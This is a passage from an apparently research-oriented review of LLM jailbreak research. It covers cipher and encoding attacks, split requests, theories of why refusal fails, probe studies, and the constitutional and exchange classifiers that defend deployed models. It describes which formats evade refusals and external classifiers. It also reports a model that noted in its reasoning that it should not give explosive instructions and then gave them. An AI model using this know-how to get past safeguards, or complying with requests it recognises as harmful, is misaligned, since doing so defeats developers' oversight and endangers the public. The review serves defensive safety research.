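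CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two thirds of the remaining 7.7% loss. Opus 4.6 lost 24.5% on that benchmark and an average of only 3.5% on the other four, partly because its score on the undisguised CloningScenarios questions rose to 97.0%, which left more room for a drop. The scores on undisguised questions are also consistent with a test of only 33 questions, in which each question is worth 3 percentage points.

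The 7.7% average loss also combines 19 ciphers with nine methods that leave the question readable. According to Zhu and colleagues, the readable methods reduce performance by single-digit percentages from Sonnet 4 upwards. If they had not reduced Opus 4.6's performance at all at maximum thinking, its average loss from the ciphers would have been about 11%. The stronger models handle some ciphers almost perfectly, but a few remain difficult for every model.

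These results weaken the older finding that encoding a request makes the answer worse. That finding still describes weaker models well, so anyone testing a small open model can expect many jailbreaks that avoid a refusal but produce a useless answer. With strong models, an evaluator can't assume that the answer to an encoded question will be poor. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe to deploy, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable.

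The methods may explain the contrast with the Llama results. A cipher keeps all the information in a question, so a model that decodes it well can recover the whole question. When a second model rewrites a question or surrounds it with a distracting scenario, some of the information may be lost or obscured, and even a larger model can't recover lost information. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, so distraction is the more likely problem. The two studies also used different model families, which could also explain the difference.

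### Decoding and reasoning

Zhu and colleagues checked whether decoding explains the losses by reading transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 working on GPQA Diamond. Success at decoding correlated strongly with success on the questions (*r* = 0.793), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The three-stage account would predict this if many failures happen at recovery. But the transcripts come from models of different strengths, and a stronger model would decode better and answer better even if neither affected the other. A correlation within a single model would be more convincing.

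Even a model that decodes a question correctly may answer it less well. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Guo and colleagues, which found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

A disguise also seems to hurt performance less when the model only has to recall a fact. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues compared models' accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy under the best of the ten strategies. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over the six columns of the table, the relative loss from disguise was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

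For the three strongest models, ranking the benchmarks by reasoning gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss (rank correlation 0.90), but for Haiku 4.5 the correlation was only 0.30. Haiku lost 30–40% on every benchmark, perhaps because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it.

Five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in other ways, including length. Disguising a typical CloningScenarios question added nearly 16,000 tokens to the input, compared with about 2,200 for GPQA Diamond. Methods that added more tokens generally caused larger losses (a rank correlation of 0.69), both among ciphers and among the other methods. A longer question gives a model more text to decode and more chances to make a mistake, so the large loss on CloningScenarios may be due as much to length as to reasoning.

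Longer tasks may suffer more. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other copies of the model. Nine of the methods, five of them ciphers, lowered its score by an average of 40%. At first the model decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitor could easily read. The researchers therefore told it to keep its work encoded, but only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher.

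The average covers losses from 1.7% to 75.6%, and methods without a cipher caused large losses too. Some of these losses may be due to poor adaptation of methods designed for single questions. One method barely affected the multiple-choice scores but caused a much larger loss here because its added text interfered with the task instructions. An attacker would presumably fix that, so the 40% figure is rough and applies only to these adaptations.

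### What the multiple-choice scores leave out

A model that can't read a multiple-choice question can still guess the answer. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right, and a relative loss calculated from zero understates how much ability the model has lost. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1% on WMDP, a relative loss of 33%, but it lost about 47% of its advantage over guessing. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the same correction only raises the loss from 2.3% to 3.2%. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap in losses between weak and strong models.

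The options also appeared in plain text, even when the question was encoded. A model that had decoded only a few words could use them to work out the topic and rule out some answers. With a request for instructions, the model would have no options to check its answer against, and it would have to recover the whole request and then write out every step correctly.

Harmless questions may also be a poor stand-in for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses they measured on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, and they measured those losses separately from whether each method gets past safeguards. A model might still be able to answer biology questions when a method is used, but refuse a harmful request presented the same way because it detects what is being requested.

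All five models come from one developer, so the data can't show whether the trend holds for other families, though Zhu and colleagues expect it to. Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and if the trend has continued, current models would lose less than 7.7%.

### Encoded requests that are harmful

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) measures recovery, refusal and harmful content separately on requests that models are supposed to refuse. It covers ten open models, from one to 27 billion parameters, and 200 requests from AdvBench in each of six forms. Three forms are ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English. The other three are Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters, and English with some letters altered.

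A grader sorted all 12,000 responses into four groups. These are the averages over the ten models:

| Form of the request | Refused | Answered on topic | Off topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| English with altered letters | 47.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 5.0% | 64.2% | 5.5% |
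| Hindi | 92.5% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 8.7% | 57.5% | 2.1% |

Writing Arabic requests in Latin letters lowered the refusal rate by 68 percentage points, but the share of requests that got on-topic answers also fell slightly. Off-topic text replaced nearly all of the lost refusals. Many of the on-topic answers were harmless too. Another grader found specific, usable harmful content in 116 responses, or 1.0% of the total. The share was at most 4.5% for any combination of model and rewritten form.

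The table also allows a rough estimate of the middle stage. If a refusal or an on-topic answer means that the model understood the request, the models understood about 30% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters and answered about 16% of those, compared with about 6% of the ordinary Arabic requests they understood. The share rose similarly for Hindi, from 6% to 21%, but fell for English, from 2% to under 1%. The models may therefore have been more willing to answer the rewritten Arabic and Hindi requests they understood, though failures of understanding account for most of the change in refusals. The estimate is rough because models that understood more requests have more influence on it.

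These failures don't mean the models couldn't read the text. Bin Safi also showed each model the rewritten requests with four possible meanings and recorded which answer letter it gave the highest probability. This test produces no written response, so a refusal can't affect it. Six of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed a check that the model could handle the question format. In the other 12, models identified the meaning 22 to 80.5 percentage points more often than they engaged with the request in an ordinary response. One four-billion-parameter model picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters but refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% in ordinary Arabic.

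Choosing from four meanings is easier than working out a request without options, so these scores probably overstate how much a model could recover by itself. Bin Safi repeated the test with the options in English to try to rule out simple matching of sounds or characters. Accuracy was lower, at 47.0% to 75.5%, but still well above the 25% expected from guessing. A model recovers less while answering normally than it can when asked for the meaning, and the usefulness formula needs the lower rate for its recovery stage.

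Asking the models to decode first narrowed the difference. In a follow-up with five models and 50 requests in each form, Bin Safi had each model rewrite the request in its ordinary script, then sent the result back as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the best case, they rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for the request in its ordinary form. Refusals tended to rise more when the model decoded more accurately. Explicit decoding was also most often the best strategy for the Opus models on the harmless questions from Zhu and colleagues. The same step can therefore improve answers to harmless questions and restore refusals of harmful ones.

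These results come from models far weaker than Opus 4.6, and most responses stopped at 96 tokens, which leaves little room for detailed instructions. Harmful content was similarly rare in a check with 256 tokens. For requests in Arabic written in Latin letters, the largest model had the highest share of on-topic answers, at 14.0%, and 4.0% of its responses contained specific harmful content. Larger models may read such requests more easily and give more real answers, as the Claude results suggest, but they may also recognize and refuse more of them.

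Grading can also hide real successes. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark with 20 kinds of rewording, includes four encodings and decodes the model's responses before grading them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which ran these rewordings on 17 systems, warns that decoding turns any response not written in the expected cipher into noise. If a model decodes the question and replies in ordinary English, the grader receives gibberish and records a failure. A low success rate for an encoding might therefore mean that the model refused, couldn't read the request, or answered in the wrong format.

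### Split requests

Researchers have much less evidence about partial reconstruction. The most direct figures come from *CONSTITUTIONAL CLASSIFIERS++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another study by Anthropic researchers. They used two methods to scatter GPQA Diamond questions across several segments, then sent them to Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

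Both methods also disguised the model's output, so the figures don't measure the loss from splitting alone. If writing in a disguised form interferes with reasoning, as Guo and colleagues found for ciphers, most of the damage could have happened after the model put the question back together. Two methods tested on one model and one benchmark also provide limited evidence for a general estimate. Cunningham and colleagues emphasize how much the two results differ and expect that attackers could find versions that reduce performance less.

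Research on ordinary conversations suggests that splitting alone can have very little effect on a model's performance. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided 600 harmless instructions into short pieces and tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems. When a single prompt listed all the pieces, the models kept 95.1% of their usual performance on average. The three smallest or weakest models kept 86–92%.

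Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered performance far more, by 39% on average. The models often tried to answer before they had all the information and then built on their mistakes. For example, a model asked for a bread recipe might write one for an oven and then struggle to adapt it when the user says they only have a frying pan. Stronger models did not lose noticeably less, and two turns were enough to cause the problem. Restating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it got with the original instructions.

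Most of this drop came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, and the score near the top of the range fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Someone who can repeat a conversation and recognize the best answer would lose less than the average drop, though a person who needed the model's help may find it difficult to recognize that answer.

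The pieces in these experiments were complete, readable statements, so recovering the instruction was easy. A partial reconstruction that cuts words apart or leaves gaps would be harder to read, so the 95.1% may be too high for it. Some of the 28 methods Zhu and colleagues tested also break up the question, but they combine this with other disguises, and the study gives no separate average for them. Stronger models lose less on encoded requests, but it is unclear whether the same is true of split ones. The results suggest that it might be when a single prompt lists all the pieces, but that strength helps much less when the pieces arrive one at a time in a conversation.

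## Theories and studies of model internals

A model may refuse a request in one format and answer it in another even when it understands both. Failure to decode a request explains poor answers, but not this difference. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalization as two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the pair as a "prominent hypothesis" about failures that researchers don't understand well.

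### Competing objectives

Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt that makes a harmful request might also tell the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the model's training favors following it. Text that opens agreeably rarely continues with a refusal, so pretraining then favors an answer.

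Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the objective that developers use in training. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training raises the average value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model gives to that response now and before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier behavior, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the odds of a refusal against an answer are

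$$\frac{\pi(\text{refusal})}{\pi(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{refusal})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})} \times e^{(r_{\text{refusal}} - r_{\text{answer}})/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward multiplies the odds of refusing by 10,000. If the earlier model was ten times as likely to answer a request as to refuse it, the trained model refuses 1,000 times for every answer. But if a prompt's wording made the earlier model ten million times as likely to answer, the trained model answers 1,000 times for every refusal, even though the reward is the same. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a prompt could overcome refusal training without hiding anything from the model.

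This explanation fits reworded requests that give the model a role to maintain or rules about how to answer. It also fits the unfinished prompts that Kim and colleagues tested, where completing the sentence competed with refusing.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining text is far more varied than the examples in safety training. A model may therefore learn from web pages to read an encoding without ever being trained to refuse encoded requests. Safety training raises the odds of refusal in the formula for the kinds of prompt it covers, but not necessarily by as much for other kinds.

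The explanation applies most clearly to reversible transformations. Wei and colleagues also apply it to translation, split words and milder synonyms, so it covers requests that can be only partly reconstructed. They extend it to some fully readable requests too, such as those for an unusual output format.

Many reframings fit both explanations. For example, a story is an unusual setting for a harmful request, and it gives the model a task that competes with refusing. A false justification may fit neither explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* classifies a harmful request posed as an educational question as a case of competing objectives. But if the model mistakes the user for a student, it has misjudged what the user wants, so helping and refusing do not conflict.

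The two explanations lead to different predictions. Larger models and more data shouldn't remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in the training objective. Mismatched generalization should get worse as models learn to process more kinds of input, unless developers extend safety training to cover them. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, an external classifier that can't decode an encoded request can't recognize that it is harmful.

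### The original evidence

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on three models from 2023, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. They labeled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and didn't score the quality of the answers. Some of the methods differ in only one feature, so comparing them is useful for testing the explanations. The table shows how many of the 32 requests got an on-topic answer.

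| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0 |
| With an agreeable opening required | 7 | 0 |
| With a neutral opening required | 2 | 0 |
| With rules against typical refusals | 8 | 5 |
| With the same rules reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Question encoded | 3 | 0 |
| Answer encoded | 2 | 1 |
| Question and answer encoded | 11 | 12 |

The rules against refusals give the clearest support for competing objectives. Reversing them kept the prompt's length and layout similar but eliminated every success on both models. The evidence from openings is weaker because they made a difference of five requests on GPT-4 and no difference on Claude.

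The encoding results are an imperfect fit for mismatched generalization. When only the question was encoded, GPT-4 refused 28 of the 32 requests and Claude refused 31. Either safety training had carried over to encoded questions, or the encoding itself triggered refusals. Answers became common only when the reply also had to be encoded. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of a reply already written affects whether the model refuses, and an agreeable opening exploits the same effect. Their main example of mismatched generalization may therefore depend partly on competing objectives.

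Comparisons between stronger and weaker models better support the prediction about capability. When both the question and the answer were encoded, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear and only 3% were on-topic answers, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34% of the requests. Chu and colleagues later found a similar difference between strong and weak models.

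Role prompts showed the opposite trend. Three popular ones succeeded 78–97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50–75% of the time on GPT-4, and at most 9% of the time on Claude. If the conflict between objectives persists as models grow, something else must have reduced its effect. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside these role prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the format without getting better at resolving the conflict.

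Later results are also mixed. The 2025 models that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested gave slightly less help with encoded and split requests than with direct ones, which suggests that safety training had come to cover those formats. In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, some models gave unsafe answers most often in English, where safety training is presumably most thorough. The theory of mismatched generalization doesn't specify how far safety training will generalize, so a researcher can attribute a high attack success rate to poor coverage and a low one to good coverage without measuring coverage. Studies of model internals can test the theory more independently.

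### Probes, directions and interventions

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the text or about the model's behavior. A linear probe for harmful requests has the form

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, *b* is a constant, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving *h* along it raises the predicted probability. Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

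An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers shift the activations along a direction while the model runs and check whether its behavior changes. However, a large shift may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce.

### From a single direction to many features

The best-known finding of this kind is stated in the title of a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. This is a causal claim, so weakening the direction should make a model refuse less, and strengthening it should make the model refuse more. If this direction fully explained refusal, every successful jailbreak might work by weakening it, and a single monitor could detect that.

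A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, described in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025), suggested that harmfulness and refusal might be separate. It found that harmful and harmless questions produce distinguishable activations even without a safety prompt, and that adding one shifts those activations in a direction associated with more refusal. A model's activations might therefore distinguish a harmful question from a harmless one while its tendency to refuse goes up or down for other reasons.

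Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found that the training method affects how a model computes refusal, so a direction that accounts for refusal in one model may not do so in another.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks depend on the same features of a prompt. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed, using only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The data had equal numbers of successes and failures, so random guessing would be right half the time.

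On new examples of familiar methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar method ranged from 41% to 64% for four of the models, depending on the model and the type of probe. It reached 79% for the fifth model, which had no explicit safety tuning.

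This poor transfer suggests that the methods exploit different features, as Kirch and colleagues conclude, but it may be partly due to how they measured accuracy. Each test on an unfamiliar method seems to have used all 300 requests without balancing successes and failures. A probe could rank those requests correctly and still score badly because its threshold between success and failure was wrong. Measuring only the ranking would help to settle this.

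To test for causation, the researchers shifted the models' activations during responses to 100 direct requests. Without any shift, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Shifts guided by a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, raised compliance to 41% or lowered it to about 5%, depending on their direction. Shifts guided by a linear probe had smaller effects, raising compliance to 28% or lowering it to 15%. The probes had therefore identified features that affect compliance. But the experiment used only direct requests, so it doesn't show that putting a request in a story or encoding it increases compliance by changing the same features.

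Kirch and colleagues also infer that the relevant features are nonlinear, meaning no single direction captures them. The larger effects of the nonlinear interventions support this, although those interventions also adjusted the activations repeatedly and had more settings to tune. The nonlinear probes had no advantage on unfamiliar methods, where the small neural network was right 57% of the time and the linear probe 59%, averaged over the five models. The researchers acknowledge that there may be a universal feature their probes can't detect.

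The finding that a single direction controls refusal can still be true if jailbreaks work in different ways. A role, a false justification and an encoding might each affect different features early on, then all weaken the same refusal signal. But if that signal were already decisive at the last token of the prompt, a probe should have detected it there and worked on new jailbreak methods too. The poor transfer is therefore evidence against the simplest version of this idea, unless the unbalanced tests caused it.

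### Reading harm through a wrapper

The probes in that study predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, instead tested whether a model's activations still show that a request is harmful when a jailbreak surrounds it. They used 20 base models, which have had pretraining but no safety tuning.

They built pairs of similar requests in which only one was harmful, such as one about printing banknotes and one about printing stage money. They put both requests from a pair into the same wrapper, either one of 257 public jailbreak templates or one of four encodings. Every wrapped example ended with the same refusal, so the probe could separate harmful from harmless examples only by differences in the request.

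Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 minus the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an error of 0. For the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, they trained probes on up to a million labeled examples and fitted these curves:

$$E_{\text{bare}} = 0.054\,N^{-0.412} \qquad E_{\text{wrapped}} = 0.172\,N^{-0.207}$$

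where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. For the smallest model, the curves give errors of about 0.07 for bare requests and 0.20 for wrapped ones. For the largest, the errors are about 0.01 and 0.07. Scale thus made harm easier to read in both cases, but the improvement was proportionally slower for wrapped requests. Their error rose from about three times that of bare requests to nearly eight times.

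To reach an error of 0.10 on the 72-billion-parameter model, the probe needed about 120 training labels for bare requests and 20,000 for wrapped ones. It reached an error of 0.05 on bare requests for models with three billion parameters or more, but not on wrapped requests for any of the Qwen2.5 models.

These results strengthen the case that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Base models are not trained to refuse, yet their activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation may be incomplete, since pretraining text can include conversations in which an assistant refuses. A probe trained on a million labels might also pick up distinctions that the model never uses.

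The finding may not carry over directly to safety-tuned models. In a side experiment that probed for whether factual statements were true, Wu and Wei found lower probe error in tuned versions of Qwen2.5 than in the base models. Tuning evidently doesn't necessarily make such information harder to read, but they didn't repeat the comparison for harmful requests in wrappers.

The study gives no separate result for encoded requests, which made up about a fifth of the wrapped examples, and the combined error doesn't show how well the probe handled them. A probe that ranked every readable request correctly but gave encoded ones random scores in the middle of the range would make errors only when comparing two encoded requests. Those pairs make up 4% of comparisons, and the probe would get half of them right by chance, so its overall error would be 0.02. That is lower than any error in the fitted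 curve for wrapped requests, so a probe could reach the reported figures without reading any encoded request.

Wu and Wei also did not test unfamiliar wrappers. They kept the requests in their training and test sets separate but used the same wrappers in both. Their results are therefore compatible with the poor transfer that Kirch and colleagues found. A probe may still detect harm inside a wrapper included in its training data, while the features that make a new kind of jailbreak succeed are hard to predict.

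### When the reasoning names the tactic

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which shows more directly, though less reliably, what they detect in a request. In their bilingual benchmark, Lee and colleagues examined 2,872 cases in which the same model refused one version of a request and answered another. The versions differed in language in 1,048 cases and in national setting in the rest. The model's reasoning was visible in 1,565 of the cases.

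In about a third of the cases, the model explicitly identified the prompt's tactic in its reasoning but complied anyway. In one example, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not provide a guide to making an explosive device, then provided one. It refused the Korean version of the same request.

The pattern depended on which language got the answer. These are the results for cases that differed only in language:

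| Where the model showed awareness of the tactic | English answered, Korean refused | English refused, Korean answered |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 36.8% | 20.5% |
| Response only | 15.3% | 22.0% |
| Both | 14.1% | 9.2% |
| Neither | 33.8% | 48.2% |

When the model answered the English version of a request, it had often noticed the tactic but answered anyway, whereas when it answered the Korean version, it more often showed no sign of having noticed. Mismatched generalization could explain the failures to notice in Korean if safety training covers Korean less thoroughly. Lee and colleagues suggest that processing a request in Korean also makes a model more likely to refuse once it notices the tactic, which would explain why the model often noticed the tactic in English but still answered.

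Changing the national setting gave a less clear result. The share with awareness only in the reasoning was almost the same whether the Korean setting led to a refusal (31.2%) or an answer (33.0%). But the share with no awareness was again higher when it led to an answer (40.9%) than when it led to a refusal (30.0%). In one example, a model refused a request involving a well-known armed group but treated a matching request about a Korean criminal network as fiction. Recognition may therefore depend on familiar names as well as on language and format.

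These figures don't measure how often models in general notice a tactic and comply. Lee and colleagues analyzed only cases where the outcome changed between versions, which left out requests that a model answered both times. Another language model sorted the cases, which could introduce errors. The published percentages also seem to include cases without visible reasoning, so the share among cases with visible reasoning is uncertain.

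A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its answer. A model can also notice a tactic without judging the request to be harmful. For example, it might correctly identify role play, which is usually harmless, and still miss the purpose behind it.

### Failing to recognize harm or failing to act

A model can answer a harmful request because it doesn't recognize the harm or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. The chance of an answer combines the two:

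$$P(\text{answers}) = P(R)\,P(\text{answers} \mid R) + \big(1-P(R)\big)\,P(\text{answers} \mid \text{not } R)$$

where *R* means that the model recognizes the harm. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of direct requests as harmful, answers 1% of those, and answers 90% of the requests it doesn't recognize. Overall, it answers about 2% of direct requests. An encoding that cuts recognition to 60% would raise this to about 37%. So would a story that leaves recognition at 99% but makes the model answer 36% of the requests it recognizes. The success rates would be the same, but the developer would need to fix a different problem in each case.

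The best evidence that models fail to recognize what encoded requests mean is that small models usually refused more often when Bin Safi had them decode the request first. Without that step, they had probably failed to connect the encoded text with its meaning. Stronger models may behave differently, since GPT-4 already refused most of the encoded questions in 2023 when it could reply in plain text.

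When a reframed request is still readable, a model that complies has more plausibly failed to act on the harm than failed to recognize it. The request is in ordinary words, probes can often detect the harm inside a familiar template, and models sometimes name the tactic before complying. But recognition can be partial, since a model may identify a topic as dangerous and still accept a false reason for asking about it. Researchers using a probe for harmful topics would count this as recognition, even though the model has misunderstood the user's purpose.

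Partial reconstruction is the least understood. None of these studies reports separately whether the activations show harm before and after a model joins the pieces of a request. A model might recognize the harm only after it has begun to answer, when the text it has already written makes a refusal less likely. Both explanations would then apply to a split request, at different moments.

A single mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain all the formats, even if they all weaken the same refusal signal. To learn which failure a format causes, researchers could send the same requests to one safety-tuned model in every format, and record both a probe's reading of harm and whether the model refuses. They would need to test the probe on formats it wasn't trained on, and use harmless requests in the same formats to check that it responds to harm rather than format. If the reading stays high while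 refusals fall, the model probably still represents the harm, but that representation no longer triggers refusal. If both fall, researchers could intervene to restore the harm signal and see whether refusals return.

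## Tests of deployed models and their safeguards

Most of the experiments so far sent requests to a model on its own. People usually reach a model through a product, where a system prompt, external classifiers and the developer's settings also affect the response. A model can therefore write a harmful answer that the user never sees.

### From a model to a product

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and no classifier blocks it:

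$$P(\text{delivered}) = P(\text{model answers}) \times P(\text{not blocked} \mid \text{model answers})$$

The format of a request can affect both how often the model answers and how often a safeguard misses the answer. Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful requests told as a story and 10% of encoded ones, and a classifier misses 2% of the story answers and half of the encoded ones. The product then delivers answers to 0.8% of the story requests and 5% of the encoded ones. Encoding therefore succeeds about six times as often as the story format against the product, though only a quarter as often against the bare model. Chu and colleagues saw this kind of change in ranking in practice, when eight defenses moved splitting from fifth place to first.

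A model's settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) ran the same multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. The success rate was 88.3% with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on, so a customer who knows only the model's name can't tell which figure applies.

Results for a bare model are more relevant to open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without a classifier. For closed models, the most realistic test is to use the product as a customer would. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes how the US Government Accountability Office did this covertly with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots first refused and later gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. The office ran only four tests across two scenarios, so the results show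 that the safeguards can fail in ordinary use but not how often they do.

### How external classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of external classifiers, based on tests of its own safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that separate permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals, from restricted content. A helpful-only model writes example requests and answers for each rule. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and otherwise transform these examples, and train the classifiers on the results.

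The transformations address mismatched generalization by teaching the classifier to recognize the same content in many formats. Robustness generally improved as the researchers added more transformations.

One classifier reads the prompt before the model replies. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer at the first token *t* for which

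$$P(\text{harmful} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t) > \tau$$

where *y* is the answer and τ is a threshold. The user has already seen the earlier text, so the classifier has to act before the harmful details appear. A lower threshold stops harmful answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all requests in a subject area. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No participant got all ten answered with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the protected prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product nearly unusable.

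The program also exposed a deployment error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. Participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

To compare the layers, the researchers ran a random 10% of the participants' prompts on several configurations. About 16% succeeded on a model without safety training and 14% on a safety-tuned one. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model often gave no harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Safety training made little difference, but participants had developed these prompts against a system that already included it.

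The researchers tested a later, more practical version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques they had left out of the data augmentation. The safety-tuned model alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and the model with classifiers blocked 95%. All the attempts concerned the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result is stronger evidence that the classifiers can handle new formats than that they can handle new subjects.

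### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately. Someone can split a request into pieces that look harmless to the input classifier, or ask for an answer in a code that the output classifier can't interpret.

For example, a user might ask for a bread recipe in which the model calls flour "snow" and the oven "the cabin". A classifier given only the answer "Leave the snow in the cabin for forty minutes" could not detect that it is about baking. If the same sentence appeared in 1,000 conversations and was about bread in ten of them, the classifier would give all 1,000 the same score, so it could block those ten only by blocking the other 990.

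An exchange classifier reads both sides, so it estimates

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_t)$$

where *x* is the prompt. It can use the user's definition of "snow" to interpret the answer. Reading both sides also helps with split requests, because a model often joins the pieces in its reply. The joined text tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier learned to block in training.

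Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by paying people to attack them. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The last two columns show how much computation each system used relative to the oldest one and the share of real traffic it refused.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
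|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models. Attackers needed more time to defeat the exchange classifier. The only attack on it that got answers to all eight questions took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the separate classifiers.

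The two-stage system reduces compute by screening every exchange with a small classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the protected model's own activations, which takes almost no extra compute. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The probe and the external classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than either alone.

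Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the program found one for the two-stage system either, but outside experts later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that most of their methods rarely got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, but an automated search did so reliably.

### Public scores for current models

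Outside organizations now publish scores for many developers' models. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* points out that system cards, academic papers and social media posts give conflicting impressions of how easy models are to jailbreak. Shared tests could reduce that confusion, but the main ones measure different things.

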